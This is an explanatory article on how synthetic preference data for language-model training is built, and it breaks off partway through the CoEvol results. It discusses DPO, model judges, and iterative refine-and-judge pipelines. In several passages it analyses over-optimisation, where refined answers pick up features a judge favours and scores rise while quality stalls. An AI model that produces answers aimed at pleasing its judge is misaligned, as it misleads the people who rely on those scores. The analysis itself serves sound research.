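# Improving preferred answers in rounds for synthetic preference data, and over-optimising against the judge

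## Preference pairs, automatic judges and why the preferred answer gets rewritten

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further to give answers people prefer. Much of this later training uses preference pairs. A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one preferred and one rejected. Training teaches the model to favour the preferred answer and disfavour the rejected one. Many papers call the preferred answer "chosen".

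People used to decide which answer in a pair was preferred, but this is increasingly done by a judge, a language model or reward model that scores an answer or picks the better of two. In some pipelines, a model called the refiner also revises the answer. The judge compares the new version with the old one, and the process repeats with the version the judge preferred. Each pass of criticism, revision and judgement is called a round. A refiner can append to an answer or rewrite all of it, and most published methods rewrite.

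*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a pair made this way. A user supplied a table of five restaurants and asked how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" was to it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, wrote at one point that two of the restaurants were in Paris, when three were. GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model from OpenAI, then revised the answer, correcting the count and keeping the outline. It also added an unrequested remark about Paris as a culinary capital. The revision became the preferred answer and the original became the rejected one.

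### What training does with a pair

The older way to learn from pairs had two steps. Developers fitted a reward model to the labels, then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-reward answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one loss function can replace both steps. Their method, DPO for short, first measures how far training has shifted the model towards or away from an answer $y$:

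$$\Delta(y)=\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The loss on one pair compares this shift for the two answers, and training minimises the average loss over all pairs:

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}=-\ln\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

The symbols mean the following.

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred ("winning") answer and $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") one.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training would write answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Training adjusts $\theta$, the model's parameters.
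- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before this training. $\Delta(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, so it is positive when the answer has become likelier since then.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant. A larger value holds the model closer to the reference.
- $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

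The formula assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a labeller prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two answers' hidden rewards. DPO uses $\beta$ times the log ratio as that reward, so the $\sigma$ term is the probability of the recorded label.

Before training, both ratios are 1, the difference is 0, $\sigma$ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3. The difference is now 5, which $\beta$ scales down to 0.5, so $\sigma$ gives 0.62 and the loss falls to 0.47. The pair's weight in the next update also shrinks, from 0.5 to 0.38, so the pairs that the model still orders wrongly influence the update most.

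The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' likelihoods, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), the likelihoods of both answers fell steadily during DPO training, even where the preferred answers were good.

A preference pair also doesn't show whether the preferred answer is good. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues imagine a dataset whose preferred answers deserve 8 out of 10 and whose rejected answers deserve 6. A model that already writes answers worth 9 may get worse if trained on it. This risk is realistic because about 80% of the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They add that two answers usually differ in many ways, and the model has no direct way to tell which differences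 made one better. If the preferred answer is both more accurate and longer, training can teach the model to write longer answers as well as more accurate ones.

So a developer wants preferred answers that are better than what the model already writes and that differ from the rejected ones mainly in ways that matter. Two arbitrary labelled samples often meet neither condition.

### Judges in place of people

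The most obvious reason to use automatic judges is price. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, since updated) puts the cost of one human preference label at about a dollar or more as of 2026, and that of a label from a strong model at less than a cent. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of how developers build this kind of data, adds that human labels vary from person to person. NVIDIA used only about 20,000 human-annotated items in all of Nemotron-4's alignment training and generated over 98% of the data synthetically. Half of those human items went into training the judge, so human opinion still entered the pipeline indirectly. However, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that model judges' preferences over long answers differ substantially from people's, sometimes because of superficial features such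 as length.

There are two kinds of judge. A scoring judge reads one answer and returns a number. A comparing judge takes a prompt and two answers to it and chooses the better answer, which is how *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines it.

There are several ways to score an answer. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a large language model rates each answer from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria written for each question. Its standard judge checks whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total positive weight. A reward model outputs numbers directly, without a written verdict. NVIDIA's reward model outputs five, for helpfulness, correctness,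 coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the score is their weighted sum.

NVIDIA tried both kinds of judge in one pipeline. For comparing, it showed each pair to a prompted language model twice, with the order swapped, because such judges can favour whichever answer comes first. It kept a pair only when the two verdicts agreed. Later it switched to the reward model. On benchmark pairs whose answers are hard to tell apart, the reward model was right 87% of the time and the comparing judge 54%, barely better than chance. The difference between scoring and comparing doesn't explain the whole gap, since NVIDIA had trained the reward model for the job on human ratings.

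Other evidence is mixed on whether comparisons or absolute scores are more trustworthy. *Who can we trust?* (2026) cites earlier work finding that comparisons tend to be more stable than absolute scores and closer to human judgement. But when *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested answers containing irrelevant features that the judge favours, comparisons flipped in about 35% of cases and absolute scores in only 9%. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored the two answers in each pair separately, and the mean gaps were only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. When asked to compare the same answers, the models still picked winners, but where the scores were closest, the winner often changed when the comparison was repeated.

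Comparing two answers is probably reliable enough when they clearly differ, but unreliable when they are nearly the same, as successive versions of one answer often are.

### Picking the best sample, or improving one

Developers usually get a preferred answer by sampling several answers from the model and letting a person or a judge choose one, as *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) notes. In the best-of-n version, the developer samples n answers to one prompt, the judge scores each one, and the highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred answer. A low-scoring one can serve as the rejected answer.

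How much this helps depends on how much the samples differ in quality and whether the judge can detect the difference. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the example of four answers with true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Picking the first answer brings a large gain, but a judge that picks any other does no better than random choice, even if its scores look sensible on average over many prompts.

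Zhang and colleagues measured the gain on open-ended medical and scientific questions, using a stronger model as a separate grader. Choosing among 4 answers beat a single answer by 7.8 points out of 100 on average, and choosing among 40 beat it by 17.2, so ten times as many samples gave a little over twice the gain. However many answers the model samples, the chosen one is still something it wrote unaided.

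The alternative is to take one answer and improve it. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues set the two procedures side by side. Write $M$ for the model that the data will train. With a judge, the pipeline draws two samples and sorts them:

$$y_1, y_2 = M(x), M(x) \qquad y_w, y_l = \text{Judge}(x, y_1, y_2)$$

With a reviser, it draws one sample, keeps it as the rejected answer, and constructs the preferred answer from it:

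$$y_l = M(x) \qquad y_w = \text{Reviser}(x, y_l)$$

CLAIR revises the answer once, with no judge to approve the revision, and keeps most of the text. The vocabulary of the original and the revision overlapped by 43%, against 39% for two samples from the same model and 24% when the stronger model wrote a fresh answer. Revision gives the developer both a better preferred answer and a pair that differs in fewer irrelevant ways. Of the four kinds of dataset compared, the revised pairs trained the best model.

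The idea goes back to Constitutional AI (Bai et al., Anthropic, 2022), in which a model criticised and revised its own answers using written principles. In Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023), a model repeatedly criticised and rewrote its own answer, with no separate check that each rewrite was an improvement. Refine-n-Judge (Cayir, Tao et al., 2025) set out to add that check by having the model compare each rewrite with the previous version.

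### Can an improved answer beat every sample?

Rewriting is attractive because a new answer can in principle combine correct parts of several samples and be better than all of them, while selection can do no better than the best sample. Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Compute as Teacher*. They had a model read eight of its own attempts at a mathematics problem and write a new answer. On about 1% of problems, the new answer was right although all eight attempts were wrong.

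One per cent is not much, and the procedure also merges several answers rather than refining one. When the model was given a single attempt, its accuracy rose from 0.79 to 0.80. With eight attempts it reached 0.85, compared with 0.81 for a majority vote, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the other attempts. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) also cites a finding that merged answers often just copy one of the inputs.

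Results for refining a single answer range from excellent to poor. Cayir and colleagues compared their final rewrites with the best of ten samples from the same model, and GPT-4 preferred the rewrites 98.4% of the time. However, GPT-4 is also a language model and may favour the same kinds of answers as the judge that guided the rewriting. Zhang and colleagues tested one round of whole-answer revision with feedback from a judge. Scores from a separate grader rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points, but the judge had access to the grading rubric when it chose what the revision should improve.

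*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) found the opposite result when rewriting and repeated sampling used the same number of tokens. Three rounds of Self-Refine take seven calls to the model, so the paper compared them with as many independent attempts as the same tokens allowed, choosing the most common answer. On 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks, rewriting scored lower than repeated sampling at every model size. For the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine and a similar rewriting method trailed by 3.6 to 10.1 points. The models were small, and each problem had a single right answer. Choosing the most common answer has no obvious equivalent for an essay or a piece of medical advice, so the result doesn't carry over directly to most preference data.

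With one exception, refinement succeeded in these studies only when the refiner received something it lacked. CLAIR supplied a stronger model, Zhang and colleagues supplied a judge with a rubric, and Jayalath and colleagues supplied seven more attempts. Mirzaei's models had only their own evaluations of their work, and they lost. The exception is Refine-n-Judge, in which one model both refined and judged the answers and still won, though only according to GPT-4.

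### Where rewriting sits in the pipeline

Song divides the process of making preference data into three stages. Response synthesis produces candidate answers. In preference evaluation, people or a judge assess them. Preference instantiation turns the assessments into a form that a training method can use, such as the pairs that DPO needs. Best-of-n follows these stages in order by sampling answers, scoring them and pairing them up.

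Rewriting fits less neatly, and Song's survey has no separate category for it. The survey puts Constitutional AI's loop of criticism and revision under evaluation, but a revision is also a new candidate, which makes it synthesis. Rewriting is most accurately seen as a loop between these first two stages. The refiner produces a version, the judge assesses it, and the refiner uses that assessment to produce the next version, all before any training.

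This loop also makes it easier to over-optimise against the judge. In best-of-n, the judge only picks one of n finished candidates, and a choice among 40 conveys no more information than the answers to five or six yes-or-no questions. In a rewriting loop, the judge's criticism can specify what the refiner should write, and each round starts from text that the judge has already approved. Features that the judge favours can therefore end up in the answer whether or not they improve it.

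A rewritten answer also needs a new assessment. With selection, a developer can check a fixed set of candidates once, in advance, which *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* lists as one reason to select rather than merge. Those checks don't cover a rewritten answer, and the judge that assesses it is often the same one that guided the rewriting. The answer's score can then keep rising after its quality has stopped improving, which is over-optimisation. Detecting this requires either people or a held-out judge whose scores the refinement never uses.

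## How a preferred answer is extended in a single round

In one round, a prompt and its current answer go in and a preference pair comes out. Most methods follow some version of these steps:

1. A model criticises the current answer against named criteria, such as correctness and clarity.
2. The refiner writes a new version that responds to the criticism.
3. A judge, or a simpler filter, checks the new version.
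4. If the new version passes, the pipeline stores it as the preferred answer, with an older or weaker answer as the rejected one. If it fails, the pipeline throws it away.

*HelpSteer3* (2025) describes a round carried out by people. Three to five annotators wrote free-text feedback on how helpful an answer was. The organisers merged their comments and sent them to a separate pool of annotators, who used them to edit the answer. More than 7,000 people contributed to the dataset, and the organisers then trained one model to write feedback and another to edit. Because the two jobs are separate, a developer who finds a bad revision can read the feedback to see whether the problem came from the feedback or the edit.

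Automatic pipelines often merge these steps or skip some. One model may write the criticism and the revision in a single output, or learn to revise without writing criticism. The check can be a full comparison by a judge or just a limit on length.

### Three additions to a one-line answer

A refiner can add content and leave the existing text alone, correct something in the text, or rewrite the whole answer. Take the question "What happens if you eat watermelon seeds?" and this short, correct answer:

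> The seeds normally pass through your digestive system undigested.

Suppose the critic finds the answer accurate and clear but incomplete. The refiner could append any of these sentences:

- **Useful:** "Rarely, swallowed seeds collect in the rectum and cause constipation or a blockage."
- **Harmless but needless:** "Watermelon is a popular summer fruit, and seedless varieties are also available."
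- **Unsupported:** "They can only cause trouble if you already have a bowel condition."

The medical literature supports the first sentence. *Gastrointestinal Seed Bezoars*, a systematic review of published cases, covers 83 children and 70 adults with seed bezoars, which are solid masses of seeds. Watermelon seeds caused 45 of the cases in children and 10 of those in adults. The mass was usually in the rectum, and constipation was the most common symptom. According to *A Rare Case Report on Bowel Obstruction due to Seed Bezoar*, seeds are small enough to pass through the stomach and small intestine, and then they lodge in the rectum, dry out and harden. Case reports can't show how often this happens, but 55 published cases is very few for such a widely eaten fruit, so "rarely" seems fair.

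The second sentence is true but doesn't help anyone who asked the question. A judge that only checks for errors has no basis for rejecting it.

The third is probably the hardest to catch, because it sounds like sensible medical caution. In the review, about a quarter of the adults had a known risk factor, but only 1 of the 83 children did. A judge would need to have this information or look it up.

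If the current answer already contained the third sentence, the refiner should delete or fix that sentence and keep the rest. A full rewrite would replace the whole answer, perhaps with "Swallowed watermelon pips usually leave the body intact, though a build-up can occasionally block the bowel." This makes much the same points as the useful extension but no longer mentions constipation. A judge can concentrate on the new sentence after an addition, but after a rewrite it has to check the whole answer again, including the parts that were already right.

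None of the pipelines described below only appends. CLAIR comes closest to leaving the original alone.

### CLAIR: a light revision by a stronger model

Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR) produced the restaurant pair, in which the model's own answer is rejected and the revision is preferred. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to act as a teacher making minimal improvements to a student's answer, so that it became clearer, more correct and more engaging. In a single output, GPT-4 Turbo wrote its reasoning about what to improve and then the revised answer. It had to copy every part that needed no correction and not mention that the text was a revision. These instructions mostly concern corrections, but they leave room for additions. The remark about Paris as a culinary capital may well have come from the instruction to make the answer more engaging.

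CLAIR discarded only revisions that were in the wrong format or changed the answer's length too much, which mostly happened when GPT-4 Turbo had misunderstood the task. This left about 29,000 pairs from 32,000 prompts. Neither filter tests whether the revision is better than the original, so the method relies on the reviser being the stronger model. A length filter can also remove good revisions of very short answers. For example, adding the useful sentence to the watermelon answer more than doubles its length, from 65 characters to 149.

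To find out how small the changes really were, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared CLAIR with three other ways of building pairs from the same prompts. They used two measures. The first is Jaccard similarity, the overlap between the two answers' vocabularies. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of distinct tokens (words or pieces of words) in the two answers, then

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

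The second is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one answer into the other.

The watermelon answers show how these measures work, counting whole words as tokens. Adding the useful sentence to the original brings in 11 new words, so the two versions share 9 of 20 distinct words, an overlap of 45%. The edit distance is 84, the number of characters added. The whole rewrite shares only the word "the" with the original, so the overlap is 1 of 23 distinct words, or 4%.

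The averages for the four datasets were as follows.

| How the pair was built | Vocabulary overlap | Edit distance in characters |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer and a light revision of it (CLAIR) | 43% | 1,108 |
| Two samples from the model, sorted by a judge | 39% | 1,258 |
| The model's own answer and a fresh one from GPT-4 Turbo | 24% | 1,607 |
| Two answers from other models, sorted by a judge | 18% | 1,203 |

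CLAIR had the smallest differences on both measures. Compared with two samples from the same model, it had only 4 percentage points more overlap and an edit distance 12% lower, though D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call its overall lead wide. Its edit distance of 1,108 characters is about the length of a long paragraph, so the "minimal" revisions still changed a lot of text. The last row has the lowest overlap but only the second-lowest edit distance, which looks odd. Edit distance depends on length as well as similarity, because two short answers can't be many characters apart however different they are.

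Neither measure accounts for meaning. The needless and the unsupported watermelon sentences each add 12 new words, so both extended answers overlap with the original by 43%, almost the same as the answer with the useful sentence. The measures show how much a refiner changed an answer, but a developer needs another check to tell whether the change improved it.

### Why a small difference gives a clearer training signal

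When two answers differ in many ways, the pair doesn't show which difference mattered. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call this a credit assignment problem. If the only change is to a count of restaurants, from two to three, a model can learn far fewer wrong lessons from the pair.

Pure appending is the simplest case, because most of the DPO formula cancels. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the text before it, and the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. When the preferred answer consists of the rejected answer plus an addition, the two share all their opening terms. Write $p$ for the shared text, $s$ for the addition with its ending, and $\Delta(s\mid p)$ for how far training has shifted the log-probability of writing $s$ after $p$. The quantity that DPO increases is then

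$$\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)=\Delta(s\mid p)-\Delta(\text{stop}\mid p)$$

Training on this pair therefore pushes the model to write the addition instead of stopping where the original answer stopped. The developer wants this when the addition is the useful watermelon sentence. When it is the needless one, the same formula pushes the model to keep writing after it has answered the question. A small difference between the two answers makes the training signal clearer, whether or not the addition is useful.

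The cancellation is exact only up to the first changed word. After that, words the two answers share follow different text, so their probabilities can differ. A correction near the start of a long answer therefore gives a noisier signal than an addition at the end, but a cleaner one than two unrelated answers would.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred answers in both datasets, but the model trained on its light revisions was better than the one trained on its fresh answers. This suggests that keeping the preferred answer close to the original helps, apart from any benefit of a stronger author.

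### SynPO: training a model to improve answers

CLAIR needs the stronger model for every revision. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2024) introduced SynPO in *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*. SynPO uses a stronger model only to produce a starting set of answers, then trains a smaller model, called a response improver, to revise answers.

Dong and colleagues began with 18,000 prompts and collected two answers to each, one from the model in training and one from GPT-4 Turbo, which they treated as the gold standard. Each training example for the improver had the prompt and the model's own answer as input, and GPT-4 Turbo's answer as the target output. They kept an example only if a scoring model rated the GPT-4 Turbo answer clearly higher, because otherwise the improver might learn to make answers worse. They then fine-tuned a copy of the initial model on the remaining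 examples.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the target answers independently instead of editing the input answers, so SynPO's improver learns to rewrite whole answers, and Dong and colleagues concede that it inevitably paraphrases. The improver is instructed to correct errors, add information, fit the answer to the question and give comprehensive detail, but it writes no criticism. The one-line watermelon answer would nearly always need extending to give comprehensive detail.

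The next step uses new prompts, about 50,000 at a time, which the model has also learned to generate. The current model drafts an answer to each prompt, and the improver rewrites it. The rewrite becomes the preferred answer. The rejected answer comes from the initial model, as it was before any SynPO training, so it is generally not the draft. SynPO repeats this cycle several times and restarts training from the initial model each time, so the rejected answers should show what that model would write. The improver rewrites each draft only once per cycle.

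In the first cycle, the current model and the initial model are the same. From the second cycle on, the difference within a pair includes both the improver's changes and everything the current model has learned so far. The pair may have a wide gap in quality, but it no longer has the small, controlled difference that CLAIR is designed to produce.

A small ranking model then filters the pairs. For experiments with Mistral 7B, Dong and colleagues used PairRM, which has 0.4 billion parameters, and kept pairs whose score difference passed a threshold of 0.20. For Llama 3 8B they used ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 itself, with a threshold of 0.02. They also removed any text that was more than half repetition. They then added a random 10,000 of the remaining pairs from each cycle to the training set.

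This filter compares the rewrite with the initial model's answer but never with the draft that the improver started from, so a rewrite that is worse than the draft can still pass. For example, the improver might replace the draft's useful sentence about blockages with the one about seedless varieties. That rewrite could pass if the ranking model ranks it above the initial model's one-line answer.

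The choice of ranking model may matter too. After four cycles, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 34.7% to 31.1% for Mistral and rose from 51.9% to 55.7% for Llama 3. Dong and colleagues think ArmoRM was better than PairRM at removing wrong answers. That is plausible, but the trained models also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking model.

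### Liquid AI: refining the best of several samples

Liquid AI builds language models small enough to run on phones and laptops. Its *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a preference dataset that combines sampling with refinement. The dataset started from about a million conversations. For each one, the model wrote five answers, which were added to the one or two already in the source data. A jury of language models scored them all. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one, with ties going to the model's own answers.

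For prompts that test instruction following, Liquid AI then used CLAIR with a larger model to refine the preferred answer. Further filters removed low-scoring pairs and undesirable behaviour, leaving about 700,000 conversations.

Liquid AI uses CLAIR differently from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, who paired each revision with the answer it came from. Liquid AI's refiner revises the best answer available, and the pipeline pairs the revision with the worst answer in the group, leaving out the answer that was revised. This gives a better preferred answer and a wider gap in quality, but the two answers can differ in many ways unrelated to the revision, so the argument for pairs with small differences mostly doesn't apply.

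### Quark: rewriting in either direction

*Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a pipeline for Alibaba's medical question answering that starts from answers real users had liked or disliked. A model identifies each answer's strengths and weaknesses in six areas, including correctness, completeness and relevance. Writing this analysis before giving a verdict raised the model's accuracy at predicting likes and dislikes from 49% to 61%, so it was still wrong 39% of the time.

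A refiner then uses the diagnosis to rewrite the answer, either correcting its weaknesses or spoiling its strengths. When it spoils a good answer, the original stays as the preferred answer and the rewrite becomes the rejected one. The pipeline borrows this idea from RMBoost, which *Boosting Reward Model with Preference-Conditional Multi-Aspect Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) introduced. RMBoost sets in advance whether the second answer should be better or worse than the first, then prompts a language model to write it that way on named aspects. In one example, the model made a summary worse in coverage and accuracy.

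A judge checks every pair in the Quark pipeline because the refiner may not follow its instructions. Xu and colleagues assessed a sample and found that 92% of the pairs based on real user feedback were in the right order, compared with 83% of the purely synthetic pairs.

Spoiling an answer to create the rejected one avoids padding the preferred answer, but length can still indicate which is preferred. In all 64 sampled pairs built from liked answers, the preferred answer was longer, averaging 650 against 400 for the rejected one. Pairs built from disliked answers showed no such pattern, with averages of 517 for the preferred answer and 537 for the rejected one. Xu and colleagues balanced the lengths when they drew the training data.

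These pairs train a reward model, which then scores the medical model's answers during reinforcement learning. The medical model isn't trained on the rewrites directly, so a mistake in one can affect it only through those scores. In a test with live users, the completion rate, which Alibaba treats as a sign of user retention, rose from 64% to 70%. The test covered the whole feedback system and didn't measure the rewriting's contribution separately.

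Quark's annotators also have a label for additions that are useful in principle but too long or too detailed. A separate part of the system, which scores answers against lists of medical criteria, ranked the two answers correctly in only about 29% of the pairs with this label, compared with 77% of those where an answer lacked a core part of the content. A scorer like this would probably penalise the watermelon answer for leaving out the risk of a blockage, but it might well give a higher score to a version that went on to describe the summer fruit.

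## How rounds are chained and which versions are kept

CLAIR revises each answer once. A pipeline can also treat an accepted revision as the next answer to improve, and carry on until the judge rejects one. The loop is short:

```
current = original answer
chain   = [original answer]
repeat at most K times:
    new = refine(prompt, current)
    if the judge prefers new to current:
        current = new
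        add new to chain
    else:
        stop
return chain
```

The "if" line is the acceptance rule. The stopping rule ends the chain at the first rejection or after K rounds, whichever comes first.

Once a revision replaces the original answer, the refiner and the judge no longer receive the original, so the loop never compares the latest version with it. The refiner also gets only one attempt to improve each version, so a chain may be short because the answer was already good or because the refiner made one bad attempt.

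### Refine-n-Judge: one model in both roles

Refine-n-Judge follows this loop closely, using a single model, such as Llama 3.3 70B, as both refiner and judge. Cayir and colleagues describe separate prompts for feedback, refinement and judgement, but their published wording combines the first two. The model writes feedback on the answer's accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance, and then rewrites the answer.

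The judging prompt contains the question and two answers, A and B. The judge model scores each answer from 0 to 10 on each of the same five criteria, adds up the scores and picks the answer with the higher total.

The pipeline alternates whether the new version is A or B, to offset any bias towards the first answer. However, the prompt tells the model to pick A if A's total is higher and B otherwise, so a new version that ties with the old one wins when it is B and loses when it is A. This conflicts with the stated design, in which the loop ends when the new version is only about as good as the old one. Ties are probably most common late in a chain, when there is little left to improve.

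One of the published examples shows how a chain develops. The prompt asks what summer means to the model, in one sentence.

- **Original:** a statement that an AI has no personal experiences or feelings.
- **First revision:** a short disclaimer, then a description of summer as a season of warmth, longer days and outdoor activities.
- **Second revision:** the same description without the disclaimer, plus a phrase about nature in full bloom.
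- **Third revision:** the same again, plus the scent of fresh flowers.

The judge preferred the second revision to the third, so the chain ended. The refiner writes out the whole answer in every round, but after the first round of this chain it mostly added to the existing text.

The cap is ten rounds, and in one experiment the average was 3.4. Chains were mostly short on TULU, a public collection of prompts and answers from which Cayir and colleagues used about 78,000 examples. In their chart of chain lengths, 36% of chains have one answer, 35% have two, 18% have three and 10% have four to six, with none longer. It is unclear from the chart whether these counts include the original answer. If they do, the judge accepted no revision for 36% of the prompts, and those chains can't supply a preference pair.

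### How much the judge and the rounds add

Cayir and colleagues tested whether the judge helped by comparing Refine-n-Judge with a refiner that kept rewriting without a judge. GPT-4, which graded the results, picked the Refine-n-Judge answer about half the time with few rounds, and up to 72.5% of the time as the number of rounds approached ten.

Without a judge, later versions were often worse than earlier ones. GPT-4 preferred the fifth revision to the second in only 33% of cases, compared with 81% when a judge approved each step. This gap probably overstates the judge's effect. With a judge, a chain reached a fifth revision only if the judge accepted five in a row, which was rare. Without one, the refiner produced a fifth revision for every prompt. The 81% therefore comes from a small group of prompts where refinement was going unusually well.

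The even result in the early rounds suggests that the judge helps mainly by stopping refinement before further rounds make the answer worse. A refiner that always stopped after two rounds might do nearly as well without a judge. The paper doesn't compare that option with the full loop.

The refined answers had a 98.4% win rate against the best of ten samples, despite using fewer model calls. Refinement took an average of 3.4 rounds at two calls each, or about seven calls, while generating ten samples and selecting one takes eleven. Some of the advantage may come from the instructions rather than the repeated rounds, because the refiner's prompt lists five criteria for a good answer, while the ten samples were apparently written from the question alone.

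Cayir and colleagues also compared the final version with a single fresh answer from the same model. GPT-4 preferred the refined answer in 89.0% of cases on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and in 84.8% and 87.3% on two sets of general conversations. The fourth task, making acronyms from titles, was the only one graded by counting correct answers instead of using a language model. Refine-n-Judge got 81.2% right, compared with 74.8% for the fresh answers. This is a modest gain of 6.4 points, though accuracy and win rates aren't directly comparable.

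### Starting from deliberately bad answers

Public datasets contain poor answers, so Cayir and colleagues tested whether the loop could repair them. They started with false answers from TruthfulQA, such as the claim that eating watermelon seeds makes watermelons grow in your stomach, and with inaccurate acronyms and padded, unhelpful replies that they had GPT-4 write.

The paper reports that accuracy on the acronyms rose by 85% and that the padded replies became 52% shorter. GPT-4's scores rose by 66% for helpfulness and 92% for truthfulness. The paper gives no starting values, so it isn't clear whether these are percentage points or relative changes.

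The drop in length shows that refinement doesn't always make answers longer, since the refiner can cut padding from the original. The other gains are weaker evidence for the loop, because a model that ignored the bad answer and wrote a new one would also have improved a lot on it, and the test didn't include that baseline.

### Training on the final answers

Cayir and colleagues then fine-tuned two Llama models on TULU, once with the original answers and once with the last answer in each chain. They tested the resulting models on three benchmarks, with a version of GPT-4 as the grader. AlpacaEval measures how often the grader prefers the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares them with a stronger model's answers and adjusts for length. On MT-Bench, the grader scores each answer from 1 to 10.

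| Model | Extra training | AlpacaEval (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 70.5 | 24.9 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original answers | 79.3 | 34.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refined answers | 84.8 | 37.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 85.1 | 39.4 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Original answers | 88.2 | 51.7 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Refined answers | 90.5 | 54.3 | 8.6 |

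Training on refined answers gave the best result on every measure, but on AlpacaEval 2.0 most of the improvement came from training on TULU's original answers. The smaller model gained 9.9 points from the original answers and another 2.7 from refinement.

These figures come from the paper's tables, which differ in places from its text. For the larger model, the text gives 91.8% on AlpacaEval and 53.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0. The 19% increase on MT-Bench in the abstract matches the smaller model's rise from 6.3 to 7.5, so it includes the benefit of the original TULU answers. Refinement accounts for the rise from 6.9 to 7.5, about 9%.

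The table and the text also disagree on the direct comparisons. In the table, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on refined answers to the one trained on original answers in 61.6% of cases at the smaller model size and 68.5% at the larger, but the text gives 70% and 75%. Also in the table, Gemini and Claude gave results close to GPT-4's, and Llama 3.3 70B gave the highest figures, 69.3% and 72.1%.

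Llama 3.3 70B is the model named as refiner and judge, so the other three graders are effectively held-out judges. They also favoured the refined data, so the improvement isn't only a matter of Llama's own preferences. But Llama rated the smaller model 5 to 8 points more favourably than the others did, as one would expect if part of the improvement appealed to that judge in particular. All four graders are language models, though.

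The same model refines and judges the answers, using the same five criteria for both. If it treats a false claim as true, it is likely to leave the claim in when refining and then give the answer full marks for accuracy when judging. Both steps can also miss faults that the criteria don't cover.

A more basic gap is that no model was trained on answers the refiner wrote from scratch. The refined answers used to train the 8B model probably came from a model almost nine times its size, and training on a larger model's answers often helps even when they haven't been revised. The results don't separate this effect from the effect of the rounds.

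Cayir and colleagues present their chains as preference data, but they trained only on the last answer in each chain, so their experiments don't test whether the chains make good preference pairs.

### CoEvol: separate roles and a stricter judge

Li, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *COEVOL*, divided each round among five agents. All five run on the same underlying model, either ChatGPT or the open model Mixtral. A round of their method, CoEvol, works as follows:

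1. Two debaters take assigned sides. One argues that the current answer is accurate, and the other argues that it isn't and suggests improvements.
2. Each debater assesses the other's argument, this time without an assigned side.
3. An advisor condenses the debate into at most three suggestions.
4. An editor rewrites the answer using the suggestions.
5. A judge compares the two versions on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, once in each order.

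The judge can declare a draw. A version gets a point for each comparison it wins or draws, and the new version replaces the old one only if it has more points. The new version must therefore win in one order and at least draw in the other. If the verdict flips when the order changes, each version gets one point and the chain ends. This rule is stricter than Refine-n-Judge's, which can accept a new version on a tie. Li and colleagues asked the judge for a direct verdict because they noticed that a model's numerical scores sometimes contradicted its written comments.

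The extra steps take a lot of compute. Each round uses eight model calls, compared with two for Refine-n-Judge's published prompts, and there can be up to three rounds. Refining 6,000 answers with Mixtral took about 30 hours on four data-centre GPUs.

Li and colleagues also ran the comparison that Refine-n-Judge lacks. They took 9,000 random examples from Alpaca, an older public dataset of uneven quality, and trained a small Llama 2 model on several versions of the answers. They used ChatGPT for every role.

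| Source of the training answers | AlpacaEval (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 8.31 | 2.28 |
| Editor alone, answering from the question | 26.15 | 4.05 |
| Advisor and editor | 30.17 | 4.09 |
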